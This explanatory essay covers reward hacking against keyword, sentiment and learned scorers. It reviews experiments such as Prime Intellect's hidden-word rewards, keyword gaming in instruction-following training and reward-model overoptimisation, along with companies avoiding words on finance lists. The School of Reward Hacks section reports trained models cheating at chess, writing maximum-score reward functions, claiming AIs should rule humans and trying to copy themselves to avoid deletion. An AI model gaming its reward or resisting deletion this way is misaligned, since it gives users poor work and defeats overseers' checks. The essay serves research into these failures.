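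### When the agent reads the text

A lexicon score can also reward an agent for text that someone else writes. A program might play a text adventure and earn a reward whenever the game's descriptions sound positive, or a robot might learn from the remarks of a human teacher. The agent can't choose the words in either case, but its actions affect which words it receives.

Suppose the game prints "You are in a wonderful garden" each time the player enters a certain room. VADER scores this sentence 0.57, based only on the word "wonderful". An agent can collect the reward indefinitely by walking in and out of the garden, without ever looking for the treasure. "You kill the dragon" may describe the best move in the game, but a sentiment lexicon will probably count "kill" as negative. The scorer fails on these messages, even though their words are literal, because a pleasant description isn't the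 same as progress.

When a human teacher provides the feedback, a robot can be rewarded for irony without generating any text itself. If the robot knocks over a glass and the teacher says "Great, again", the robot receives a reward of 0.62, assuming that "great" is the only word in the remark that is in the lexicon. If the teacher says nothing when the robot delivers a glass safely, spilling earns a higher reward than delivering. The robot would learn to provoke sarcasm, and the share of sarcastic remarks in its training data would rise. The teacher can break this cycle by saying "bad" instead, provided that she realises how the robot is interpreting her.

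## Experiments that reward or penalise keywords

In experiments published in May 2026, Prime Intellect planted rewards for single words to see when a model would start to exploit them. The company's post was not peer reviewed and covers models of one to three billion parameters. The company also used the post to launch a programme of free training runs for outside researchers, so it had some interest in showing that cheap experiments work.

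### A hidden reward for one word

Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to write short texts. A program checked each text against the rules in the prompt, and this *visible* reward was usually the share of rules that the text followed. A *hidden* reward, which the prompt never mentioned, was 1 if the text contained a chosen word and 0 if it didn't. With a weight *w* for the hidden part, the model trained on

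$$\text{combined}=(1-w)\times\text{visible}+w\times\text{hidden}.$$

In the main task, the model wrote about the benefits of exercise under nine rules, such as writing exactly five sentences, avoiding commas and using the word "energy" at least twice. The hidden word was "silver". If *w* were 0.2, a text that broke two rules but contained "silver" would score 0.82, while a text that followed every rule but lacked "silver" would score 0.80.

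To compare words, Prime Intellect dropped the rules and asked for a story about an ancient forest. It rewarded one word per run, and each run had 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The last column of the table follows from the starting frequencies.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half of the stories had it | Chance that a first batch contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
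| whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 100% |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | nearly 100% |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 87% |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 45% |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 33% |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 18% |

All the starting frequencies match whole numbers of stories out of 640. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three, and their order could easily have been different in another sample.

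"Forgotten" and "midnight" both spread about as fast as they would if each step multiplied the odds of using the word by about 1.25. At that pace, "ocean" and "copper" would have needed about 25 steps and "Tuesday" 28, but all three took much longer. Prime Intellect writes that the effect of frequency flattens out below 1%. This fits "ocean" and "copper", which finished one step apart, but not "Tuesday".

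Part of the delay arises because fewer than one batch in five contains "Tuesday" at the start, and the model can't learn that the word is rewarded from a batch without it. But the first "Tuesday" should appear after five or six steps on average, so this doesn't explain most of the delay. Perhaps a weekday is hard to fit into a forest story.

The post concludes that a model can learn rare hacks, but slowly. This is a reasonable reading of the results for a word that appears once in 640 stories. But a phrase that the model writes once in a million texts would appear about once in 7,800 batches of this size, so most training runs would end before the model had any chance to learn from it.

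"Whisper" was in most stories before training, so a reward for the word could raise that share by at most 16 percentage points. In forest stories the word often describes leaves or the wind, so the reward probably goes mostly to figurative language that the model was already using.

### When the task competes with the word

Prime Intellect then returned to the exercise task and changed how hard it was to earn the visible reward. The prompt and the hidden reward for "silver" stayed the same.

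| How the text earned its visible reward | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of the texts had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Only by following every rule | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| By following the single easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| By following any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| By the share of all rules followed | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| By the share of seven rules followed | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

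The post explains this as competition between the two rewards. The training algorithm compares each text's score with the average of its group and makes the texts that score above average more likely. If every text in the group fails the task, or every text passes, only "silver" makes their scores differ. A task the model can gradually improve at gives it something else to learn.

The two tasks with a visible reward of 1.0 from the start left equally little to learn, yet they finished four steps apart. Small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance. The explanation also fits the last two rows poorly. When all the rules counted, the model improved more than when seven did, but it adopted "silver" 19 steps sooner.

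The model adopted "silver" faster under a rule that no word may contain the letter "v", even though using "silver" always breaks that rule. According to Prime Intellect, so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the rule capped the visible reward, and once that reward stopped rising, the model could improve only the hidden one.

The penalty for breaking the rule was probably also too small. If the new rule is one of ten that count equally, breaking it loses a tenth of the visible reward, so adding "silver" still raises the total reward whenever *w* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A text that already contains "improve" or "have" has broken the rule, so adding "silver" brings no further penalty.

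Telling the model to avoid the subject didn't help either. When the prompt told it not to write about metals or metallic colours, its use of "silver" began rising sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. The gap was smaller for a model with three billion parameters, at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely, and that small models handle "do not" poorly. When another version of the prompt allowed the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, use of "silver" began rising sharply at step 51 in the smaller model but not within 100 steps in the larger one. This result is hard to explain and may not recur.

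The post also reports that the hidden reward varies most within a group around the time the hack takes off. This follows mostly from the formula for variance. If a share *p* of texts contains the word, the variance of a yes-or-no reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. A developer who waited for the peak would be warned when about half of the texts already contained the word.

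### Copper and Tuesday

In the forest stories, Prime Intellect also tracked words that earned no reward. When "Tuesday" was the rewarded word, nine of these changed in frequency by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12, and "river" and "whisper" by 10 each, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Prime Intellect interprets this as a shift from atmospheric fairy tales to adventure stories.

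The rise of "whisper" doesn't fit this very well. It sounds like a fairy-tale word and was already in about 84% of the stories. An increase of 10 percentage points would put it in nearly all of them, so the stories may also have become more alike.

Rewarding "copper" changed almost none of the other words, which is consistent with the post's examples, "copper key" and "copper-colored leaves". An adjective can go before a noun already in the text, whereas "Tuesday" has to be attached to an event. This may also be why "copper" spread more than twice as fast as "Tuesday", although the two words were almost equally common at the start.

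This result is the most relevant to modifiers in the post. A phrase like "copper-colored" changes so little else that a reader comparing stories from before and after training might not notice anything.

The comparison still covers only two words, with two phrases as examples. Prime Intellect counted only whether the word was present, so we don't know whether training made the colour meaning more common relative to the metal meaning or left the ratio unchanged, as the formula for the ideal policy predicts.

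The comparison of original and trained texts described earlier would settle this. At the starting frequency, the untrained model would have to write about 32,000 stories to produce 100 with the word. A model this small can do that with little compute, and a program can pick out the 100 so that no one has to read the rest.

### Steering towards a word list

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues had already steered GPT-2 towards lists of topic words, without training it, in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). Before each word, their program calculates which small changes to the model's internal record of the text so far would raise the total probability that the next word is on the list. It applies such changes three to ten times, and the model then predicts the next word from the altered record.

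Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked steering quickly leads to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". They therefore add a KL penalty and blend the steered predictions with the original model's before choosing a word. The program can also write several passages, discard the repetitive ones and keep the one that scores best. Even so, human judges found only about half of the passages steered by word lists to be on topic.

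A list of topic words is harder to game than a list of positive words. In one example, a model given the opening "The potato" and steered toward a list of science words wrote a passage about health studies at Johns Hopkins University. The change of subject was intended, and the passage included unlisted words like "health" as well as listed ones. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues used a small trained classifier instead of a list.

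Word lists can also hide a failure if researchers use them to judge the result. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) reuses the seven topic lists from 2019, which cover subjects such as religion, space and the military. To measure whether a text is on topic, it adds synonyms to each list and calculates the share of the text's words that appear on the expanded list. A passage in which a reporter bombards a minister with questions could count as military on such a measure, because the score doesn't distinguish literal from metaphorical uses of a word.

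In *Sentiment- and Keyword-Controllable Text Generation in German with Pre-trained Language Models*, Żal, Lu and Gu trained a German version of GPT-2 to write positive or negative reviews on request, with a neural classifier as the reward. They then required each of its hotel reviews to include three keywords that themselves expressed sentiment, and enforced this by raising the probability of words similar to the keywords.

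When all three keywords were neutral nouns, such as "lobby", the model used 66% of them. When two were sentiment-laden adjectives and one was a noun, it used only 37%. The model used keywords from positive sets about as often in positive reviews (56%) as in negative ones (60%), and used those from negative sets much less often in both (17% and 26%). The classifier still rated 97% of the reviews as having the requested sentiment. A list of positive words would therefore have matched many words in the negative reviews.

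Little in the published samples looks like sarcasm. One negative review begins with "never again" and continues with the German for "relaxation loving happy!" Another says the room was "bed cheerful radiant" before complaining about a dirty shower. The program inserted the three keywords side by side without forming a grammatical sentence.

One positive review mentions "schrecklich vertrauenswürdigem Essen", or terribly trustworthy food. As in "terribly good", the negative word strengthens the praise, and the text remains positive. But the review had to include both positive and negative keywords, so the phrase may be an accident of putting them side by side.

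Readers found reviews less fluent when the model was forced to use sentiment-laden keywords. They rated these reviews 2.4 out of 5 for fluency if positive and 2.0 if negative, compared with 3.5 and 3.8 for reviews the same model wrote without forced keywords. This part of the study was small, with 14 readers for each text and each figure based on only one to three texts.

### Keywords as instructions

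Keyword scorers are now also used to train chatbots to follow instructions. A user may ask for an answer that contains a certain word, and a short program can check whether it does. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) rewarded models during training for meeting such requirements. In some cases the model had to use a word a set number of times, put it in a set position, or avoid it. Other requirements concerned length or layout. The model could read these requirements in its prompt, whereas the reward for "silver" was hidden.

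The training made an eight-billion-parameter model called Tülu better at satisfying the checkers, raising its score on the keyword requirements of a standard test from 79.3% to 95.4%. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge the general quality of a chatbot's answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. GPT-4.1 also rated how well the answers dealt with the user's actual request, and gave higher ratings to those from before the training.

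Pyatkin and colleagues print an extreme example of this. The prompt is a maths problem about a flower shop that wants to choose the most profitable discount. The answer must have at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times and include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model repeatedly wrote these five words in bold and didn't attempt the problem.

The prompt made a literal use of "shoulder" unlikely, but a good writer would probably have used the common idiom. A sentence saying that a shop can shoulder the cost of a discount would have passed the checker and stayed on the subject. Repetition was enough, though, because the reward didn't measure whether the response answered the question. The paper presents this as a single extreme example, and it doesn't show how often trained models choose a list of words over an idiom.

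Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, repeated this kind of training with Tülu and two newer models. They trained each newer model both with and without written-out reasoning, for five set-ups in total. On average, the models met the requirements of 27% of test prompts before training and 45% after. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of the quality of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

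Quality also fell, by 1.3 points, on prompts where the model had met the requirements both before and after training, so the decline didn't come only from meeting requirements the model used to miss. The decline was largest for requirements about individual words, though most of these concern the words' form, such as making each word start with the next letter of the alphabet.

Requirements to include a word can lead to endless lists, as in the flower shop example, while limits on repetition make it safest to say almost nothing. When a prompt asked what a piece of code does and allowed no word more than five times, one trained model answered "config". Before the training, it had described the code in three sentences and met the same limit.

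Yoon and colleagues had the judge consider only how well an answer dealt with the request. Some loss of quality is unavoidable on that measure, because even the best summary in alphabetical order will read worse than an ordinary one, but this doesn't justify a one-word answer.

They also tried raising the KL penalty on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A penalty 50 times the usual one restored the quality of the model's answers but prevented it from learning nearly everything the training was supposed to teach. The model met the requirements of only 23.0% of the test prompts, compared with 22.2% before training.

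Commercial models show the same gap, although their training is less well documented. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked to include exactly five numbers in an answer, it passed the check with "No. 0 1 2 3 4". Three AI judges gave this answer an average of 2.0 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for the model's answer to the same request without the number requirement.

### Learning from examples of gaming

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to game simple graders will misbehave in other ways. They collected 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 harmless tasks. In each dialogue, the user asks for something and explains how the answer will be graded, and the assistant gives a poor answer that scores well.

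The clearest keyword task in the set is to write an email that the user will grade on whether it includes polite phrases. An assistant can pass by filling the email with such phrases and neglecting its purpose. Other graders check for short sentences or run a few tests on code. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and a second check removed those with harmful or dishonest answers.

Taylor and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 and three other models to imitate the answers. The trained models exploited graders they hadn't seen before, including some that rewarded repeating a key phrase. They also preferred graders who were likely to overlook poor work. When asked to write reward functions for themselves, they wrote ones that gave the highest possible score. When the trained GPT-4.1 played chess on a computer where it could alter the program, it tried to cheat 94% of the time.

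GPT-4.1 also sometimes produced answers unrelated to grading, such as claims that AIs should rule over humans or attempts to copy itself to avoid deletion. These were generally less common than in models that other researchers had trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice.

Training on the coding tasks alone didn't produce this wider misbehaviour, but training on a broad mixture that included tasks like overoptimised poetry did. This suggests that the language tasks mattered, but doesn't isolate the effect of the phrase-graded ones. These models also read the grading rule and copied finished examples of gaming it, whereas Llama had to discover "silver" by trial and error. The study therefore doesn't show that a model rewarded for a keyword would go on to cheat at chess, and Taylor and colleagues call for tests with more realistic tasks and training methods.

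### Penalising a list of dull replies

Early neural chatbots often gave replies like "I have no idea", which suit almost any question. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li and colleagues (2016) listed eight such replies and used the list in a reward. A language model estimated how likely each chatbot message was to draw a dull reply, and the reward was lower when that likelihood was higher. It was therefore based on the reply a message was likely to receive, rather than on whether the message itself contained a listed phrase.

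For a single phrase, the reward is the negative logarithm of its probability as the next reply. A message that would draw the reply "I have no idea" 5% of the time gets a reward of about 3.0, and one that would draw it 1% of the time gets 4.6. The 2018 survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* describes the aim as keeping the user engaged by avoiding messages that are too difficult to answer. It also describes a second reward that discourages the chatbot from sending nearly the same message twice in a row.

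Li and colleagues knew that no list could cover every dull reply. They expected the penalty to spread to many unlisted ones anyway, because the model represents similar replies in similar ways. This is plausible, but a model estimates which replies a message will get, so a message can score well without being easier for a person to answer.

*Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation* (2023) penalises a chatbot's reply for resembling replies on a list. A neural network turns each sentence into a series of numbers that partly reflects its meaning, and the penalty grows as the reply's numbers get closer to those of a listed reply. Plain string matching doesn't measure meaning, so penalising listed strings can change a text's wording without changing its content.

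## How people write when a word list scores them

A person who knows a program will count certain words can look up the list and avoid those words. Public companies in the United States have a reason to do this. Some investors use programs that count negative words to rate the tone of the annual and quarterly reports these companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### A word list for finance

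Researchers long used the Harvard list to count negative words in company reports. The list comes from the General Inquirer, the 1960s dictionary that also did poorly on product reviews. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, checked it against 50,115 annual reports from 1994 to 2008. They concluded that 73.8% of its matches were words that aren't usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "costs", "board" and "vice" (as in "vice-president"). A few very common words account for much of that figure, because it is a share of matches rather than of entries. Some errors also depended on the industry. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation, the word "mine" made up more than a quarter of the negative count.

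Loughran and McDonald made their own list by going through every word that occurred in at least 5% of the reports and considering how companies usually used it. Their list has 2,337 negative words, including "misstatement" and "litigation". About half of them are also on the Harvard list when it is expanded to include all the forms of each word. A report's score is the share of its words that are on the list. The score ignores negation because Loughran and McDonald didn't expect companies to write phrases like "not terrible earnings".

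When the reports were sorted into five groups by their share of negative words, the Harvard list showed no clear relationship with stock returns over the next few days. With the finance list, reports with a higher share of negative words had lower returns. The relationship is very weak for a single report, with a correlation of −0.021, but an investor who trades thousands of stocks may still find it useful. Larocco (2015), in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis (Digest Summary)*, describes a later comparison on more than 77,000 annual reports, in which the finance list also did better than Diction, a general-purpose program.

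Loughran and McDonald foresaw that managers would avoid the words on a short list if they knew those words lowered their share price, so they used a long list to make this harder. But the 30 most common words on it account for half of all its matches, so a company can still improve its score considerably by avoiding a few dozen words.

### Counting the machine readers

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, tested whether companies adapt in this way. They used the SEC's public log of who downloaded which report, which ends in June 2017. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day or was a known web crawler. By this measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. The investors with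 the most machine downloads were Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, two hedge funds that trade by algorithm.

A company can't know in advance how many machines will download its next report, so Cao and colleagues estimated its expected machine readership from the previous four quarters. They took the natural logarithm of the average number of machine downloads per report, counting only downloads in the first week after each report came out. The download log doesn't record what a program did with a report, so some of these machines may have stored the text without analysing it, or analysed it without using this word list.

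### Before and after 2011

The publication of the finance list in 2011 served as a natural experiment. Cao and colleagues compared reports from before that year with reports from 2012 to 2016, using the regression

$$\text{negative words}=\beta_1(M\times\text{Post})+\beta_2M+\text{controls}+\text{company effect}+\text{year effect}.$$

*M* is expected machine readership, and Post is 1 for reports from 2012 onwards and 0 for earlier ones. The year effect removes changes shared by all companies, such as the recovery from the financial crisis. The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and some versions of the regression replace it with an industry effect. The important number is β₁, which is negative if, after 2011, companies with more machine readers cut back on negative words more than other companies did.

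| | Finance list | Harvard list |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of negative words per 100 | 1.63 | 4.04 |
| β₁ with industry effects | −0.062 | +0.010 (not significant) |
| β₁ with company effects | −0.050 | +0.029 |

Multiplying β₁ by one standard deviation of machine readership (1.76) gives a fall of 0.09 to 0.11 finance-list words per 100, or about 10 of the roughly 163 negative words in a 10,000-word report.

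This probably overstates the typical difference between two companies. Much of the variation in machine readership comes from its large growth over the years, which the year effect removes. In a separate regression, the year and the company's characteristics explained about 92% of the variation. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 0.5, which corresponds to two or three words in a report of 10,000.

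Cao and colleagues also found that, among words on the finance list but not the Harvard list, companies had cut back most on "restructuring", "termination" and "restatement". The ten words with the largest percentage falls became 10% to 35% less frequent. This comparison covers all companies, so it doesn't show that those with many machine readers caused the falls.

### Avoidance or better news

A company may also use fewer negative words because fewer bad things have happened to it. The Harvard list is supposed to help separate the two explanations. For example, it counts both "decline" and "decrease" as negative, while the finance list counts only "decline", because a decrease in costs is good news. If a company changes "a decline in sales" to "a decrease in sales", its finance count falls and its Harvard count stays the same. If its sales stop falling, it needs neither word and both counts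 fall.

But Loughran and McDonald's results weaken this comparison. Most of the Harvard count consists of words like "tax" and "capital", which have little to do with good or bad news, and a thriving company may write more about its taxes. Better news could therefore lower the finance count without lowering the Harvard count.

Cao and colleagues interpret the small rise in Harvard words as a sign that managers replaced words with synonyms. They write that finance-list words replaced Harvard words, but their estimates suggest the reverse. They don't report which words replaced which, so their synonym explanation is a guess. Comparing pairs such as "decline" and "decrease" would test it more directly.

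The timing is better evidence. Cao and colleagues plotted the difference between the two counts for the third of reports with the most expected machine readers and the third with the fewest. The two groups moved together until 2011 and then diverged. Better news could explain this only if companies with many machine readers started doing better than the others at about the time the list appeared, in ways that the controls for size, profitability, sales growth and stock returns don't capture. This is possible, but avoidance seems more likely.

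Adding controls for accounting misstatements, bankruptcies and forced CEO departures changed β₁ for the difference between the two lists only from −0.079 to −0.078. But these events are rare, and the reported estimates don't control for restructurings, even though "restructuring" is the word whose use fell most in absolute terms.

The date of the event is also somewhat uncertain, because Loughran and McDonald had put a version of their paper online in January 2009. Cao and colleagues point out that it had only 10 citations before 2011, compared with 243 by 2013. If some companies reacted early, the comparison would probably underestimate the effect. A bigger complication is that the SEC phased in a requirement for machine-readable financial statements between 2009 and 2011. This may have made companies think more about machine readers, though it doesn't explain why they would avoid the words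 on this list.

Companies with the most to gain from a better score seem to have reacted more strongly. For the difference between the two lists, β₁ was −0.102 for companies about to raise a lot of money and −0.075 for the rest, though the gap is only weakly significant (*p* = 0.07 in a one-sided test). β₁ was −0.054 in industries with a high risk of lawsuits and −0.090 elsewhere (*p* = 0.03). The weaker reaction in high-risk industries fits with companies avoiding negative words, because playing down bad news gives shareholders grounds to sue.

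### What holds companies back

Cao and colleagues describe this trade-off with a simple model. A company chooses how much to inflate the tone of its report, *a*. A trading program reads the report and buys more stock if the tone is better, which raises the share price. The company values each unit of share price at *k* but pays a cost of *ca*² in lawsuits and lost reputation. Its best choice is

$$a^*=\frac{k}{4c}\times\frac{V}{V+N},$$

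where *V* is the variance of the company's true value and *N* is the variance of the errors the program makes in reading the report. The company inflates its tone more when doing so is cheap. It also inflates more when the program reads accurately, because the program then places larger trades on what it reads. The model assumes that traders don't fully correct for the inflated tone.

The cost *c* limits how far a company will go for a higher score, much as the KL penalty limits a model, but it applies to misleading readers rather than to writing something unusual.

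If all companies inflated their tone, investors would eventually ignore it. Cao and colleagues find that the finance list did predict stock returns less well after 2011. They acknowledge that trading signals often weaken after publication, so the decline doesn't have to mean that companies were manipulating the list.

### Other lists, newer programs and voices

Loughran and McDonald also published lists of words to do with lawsuits, uncertainty and confidence. After 2011, companies with more machine readers cut back on these words too, including both hesitant ones like "could" and "possibly" and emphatic ones like "always" and "must". Avoidance of the listed words explains both changes, because Loughran and McDonald had linked both kinds of word to poorer stock returns. Better news might make a company less hesitant, but it is harder to see why it would also make the company less emphatic.

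Cao and colleagues repeated the test with BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that takes the whole sentence into account. The download log had already ended, so they estimated machine readership from the share of each company owned by investors who advertised AI jobs, and from the supply of technology graduates where its investors were headquartered. On both measures, companies with more machine readers wrote a smaller share of negative sentences after BERT appeared.

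This evidence is weaker than the 2011 comparison. It covers only one year after the event, 2019, and it has no second scorer to compare with, whereas the 2011 comparison had the Harvard list. The version of BERT that rated the sentences comes from a 2020 paper, so companies are unlikely to have tested their drafts on it. They may have known that programs were getting better at reading, or they may have had less bad news.

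Executives may also adapt how they speak. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, had coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. Cao and colleagues used software to rate the sound of executives' voices in 43,462 recordings of conference calls from 2010 to 2016. When machine readership was one standard deviation higher, the voices sounded 0.28 standard deviations more positive. Machine readership was much more weakly related to how excited they sounded.

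The estimate for positive voices hardly changed when Cao and colleagues accounted for whether the company's earnings had beaten expectations. But this part of the study doesn't compare calls from before and after an event, and it assumes that investors who download a company's reports by machine also analyse its calls that way. It shows a correlation between machine downloads and positive voices, but not whether executives changed how they spoke because software might analyse their calls.

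### What companies write instead

None of these results shows that companies write more figuratively. Cao and colleagues measured only the count of words on the finance list, and a company can lower that count without using a metaphor. It can replace "decline" with "decrease", which is also literal, or leave the sentence out. Writing that sales "softened", which is a metaphor, would also lower the count if "softened" isn't on the list.

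Companies are more likely to get around a list by using modifiers. Loughran and McDonald expected writers to avoid negative words and qualify positive ones, "often in ways not easily detected by a parsing program". A company might write that it "did not benefit" from a change in the market. Loughran and McDonald therefore check whether any of six negations, such as "not" or "never", occurs in the three words before a match from their list of 353 positive words.

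This check catches "did not benefit" but misses longer constructions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is Positive Sentiment in Corporate Annual Reports Informative?* (2019) illustrates how word counts go wrong with a sentence from a company report that mentions the ability to "gain market share and customer loyalty" but is clearly negative overall. According to the post, word counting is only about 45% accurate. Nothing suggests that the company was trying to fool a program.

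Researchers could test Loughran and McDonald's prediction on the same reports by sampling positive words from before and after 2011, having people mark which ones the rest of the sentence cancels, and comparing companies that have many machine readers with those that have few. Cao and colleagues left positive words out of their main tests because earlier studies had found them uninformative. Their results are therefore closest to an experiment that penalises negative words, and provide little evidence about the effect of rewarding positive ones.

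Companies also have advantages that a model in training usually lacks. Their writers can read the list and pick a synonym before they submit anything, while a model that receives only its scores has to find the synonym by trial and error. The writers also know what the report has to tell its readers. A company that fails to mention a fall in sales may end up in court, but a model rewarded only for a low count of negative words is not penalised for leaving it out.

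## Whether learned scorers and added constraints remove the problem

A word list gives a word the same value in a compliment and in a complaint. One response is to replace the list with a learned scorer, which rates the whole text and can in principle tell praise from sarcasm. Another is to keep the scorer and add a constraint that makes its errors harder to exploit. Researchers have studied learned scorers under optimisation much more closely than word lists, but they have rarely examined irony or idiom.

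### Sentiment classifiers

According to an account on an online forum, OpenAI once accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a neural network that rewarded positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's story ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Another participant suggested that the scorer was weak and probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The account is second-hand and includes no samples or counts, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

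As described, the weddings were literal and cheerful, so the scorer correctly rated them positive. The model had changed the subject, like a summary of a warehouse fire that dwells on the grateful neighbours. Even a scorer that detected all sarcasm would have allowed this, because the reward depended only on how positive the text was.

In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, Anand and Getzen (2024) rewarded a GPT-2 model for writing film reviews that a small neural classifier rated as positive. The mean sentiment of its responses to held-out prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.80. These scores apparently came from the same classifier that supplied the reward, so the increase has the same weakness as the rising VADER scores in Padula and Soemers' runs.

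Training had barely changed the model's weights. When Anand and Getzen amplified a few internal signals associated with negative words, the mean fell back to 0.43. Evidently the model could still write complaints, and training had only made them rarer. This roughly fits the formula for the ideal policy, which reweights the original model's texts.

### Three ways a learned reward goes wrong

A learned scorer depends on the texts people labelled to train it. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, describe three ways this training data can lead it to reward bad text. Annotators may repeat the same mistake, or an irrelevant feature may happen to correlate with good labels. The labelled texts may also include nothing like what the policy later writes, so the scorer's ratings of that writing are arbitrary.

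Researchers demonstrated the effect of a repeated mistake with Sudoku, because a program can check whether a grid is valid. They trained a classifier on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. The grids labelled valid included 500 invalid ones, which were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7.

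Pang and colleagues then used the classifier to reward a model for completing grids. The model's average reward rose above 0.8, and about 85% of its grids ended in 7. The share of valid grids stayed below 15% throughout training, compared with 74.7% for a model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid.

The test data could not have revealed this flaw. Only one grid in 2,000 ended in 7, and the test grids came from the same mislabelled collection, so accepting a grid that ended in 7 would have counted as correct.

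The scorer in their translation experiment is closer to a word list. It rated each word of an English translation as correct or not, using labels from professional annotators. The annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of errors, and after training, more than three-quarters of the model's translations contained an ellipsis. The translations didn't get any closer to the human versions.

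In another run, the model kept using the word "conduct", which is rare but had almost always been labelled correct. It wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". This scorer was a neural network, but it had in effect learned a keyword list, and the model scored well with a sentence in which the keyword is meaningless.

The third kind of failure appeared in a summarising task. The reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to the source articles, and the classifier's training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. The model optimised against this classifier wrote summaries of one or two tokens more than 90% of the time. Pang and colleagues present these experiments as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

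### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows as optimisation continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model (the "gold" model) in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one.

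The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the small model's score went on rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the scorer's errors reduce them (this β is not the KL coefficient). For best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* texts and keeps the one that scores best, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak.

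If a score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, as in the first section's example of picking the best of 100 texts, selecting for a higher score should still raise true quality, but by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues point out that the fall in true quality therefore requires some other kind of error. A construction that the scorer misreads every time would be one example.

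*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same overoptimization pattern in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't fix it and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) works out how far a policy can move, given a certain amount of training data, before further optimisation stops helping. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of labelled comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed, so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of divergence. For scale, keeping the best of 100 texts uses about 3.6. More labels therefore improve a learned scorer slowly, and they don't improve a fixed word list.

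### Errors that pay and errors that don't

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models built on the same two model families. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in reward was not matched by higher ratings from two stronger reward models. True quality, as far as the stronger models can measure it, mostly levelled off instead of falling.

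They also asked the models ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, towns and companies that don't exist. The Qwen scorer tended to reward confident details, while the Llama scorer tended to reward careful-sounding answers that explained how to look something up.

| Model | Invents details about something nonexistent | Leaves a factual question unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 83% | 10% |
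| Qwen trained with the Qwen scorer | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen trained with the Llama scorer | 17% | 67% |
| Llama before training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama trained with the Qwen scorer | 100% | 10% |
| Llama trained with the Llama scorer | 30% | 98% |

Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a wrong answer the user suggests, was an exception to this pattern. Both scorers rewarded sycophantic answers about as much as other answers, although the stronger models rated the sycophantic ones much lower. After training, the models were about as sycophantic as before.

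This fits the earlier prediction that training leaves the relative odds of texts with equal scores unchanged, whether the scorer misses sycophancy or irony. Wang and colleagues tested factual answers from models with one to two billion parameters, so their results support the reasoning but don't test it on figurative language.

### Habits at the level of words

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the scores with two sentiment lexicons, Bing Liu's list and AFINN-111. More positive words scored higher, but this reversed when the question was about the *worst* thing ever. A word list can't adjust this way because its values don't depend on the question.

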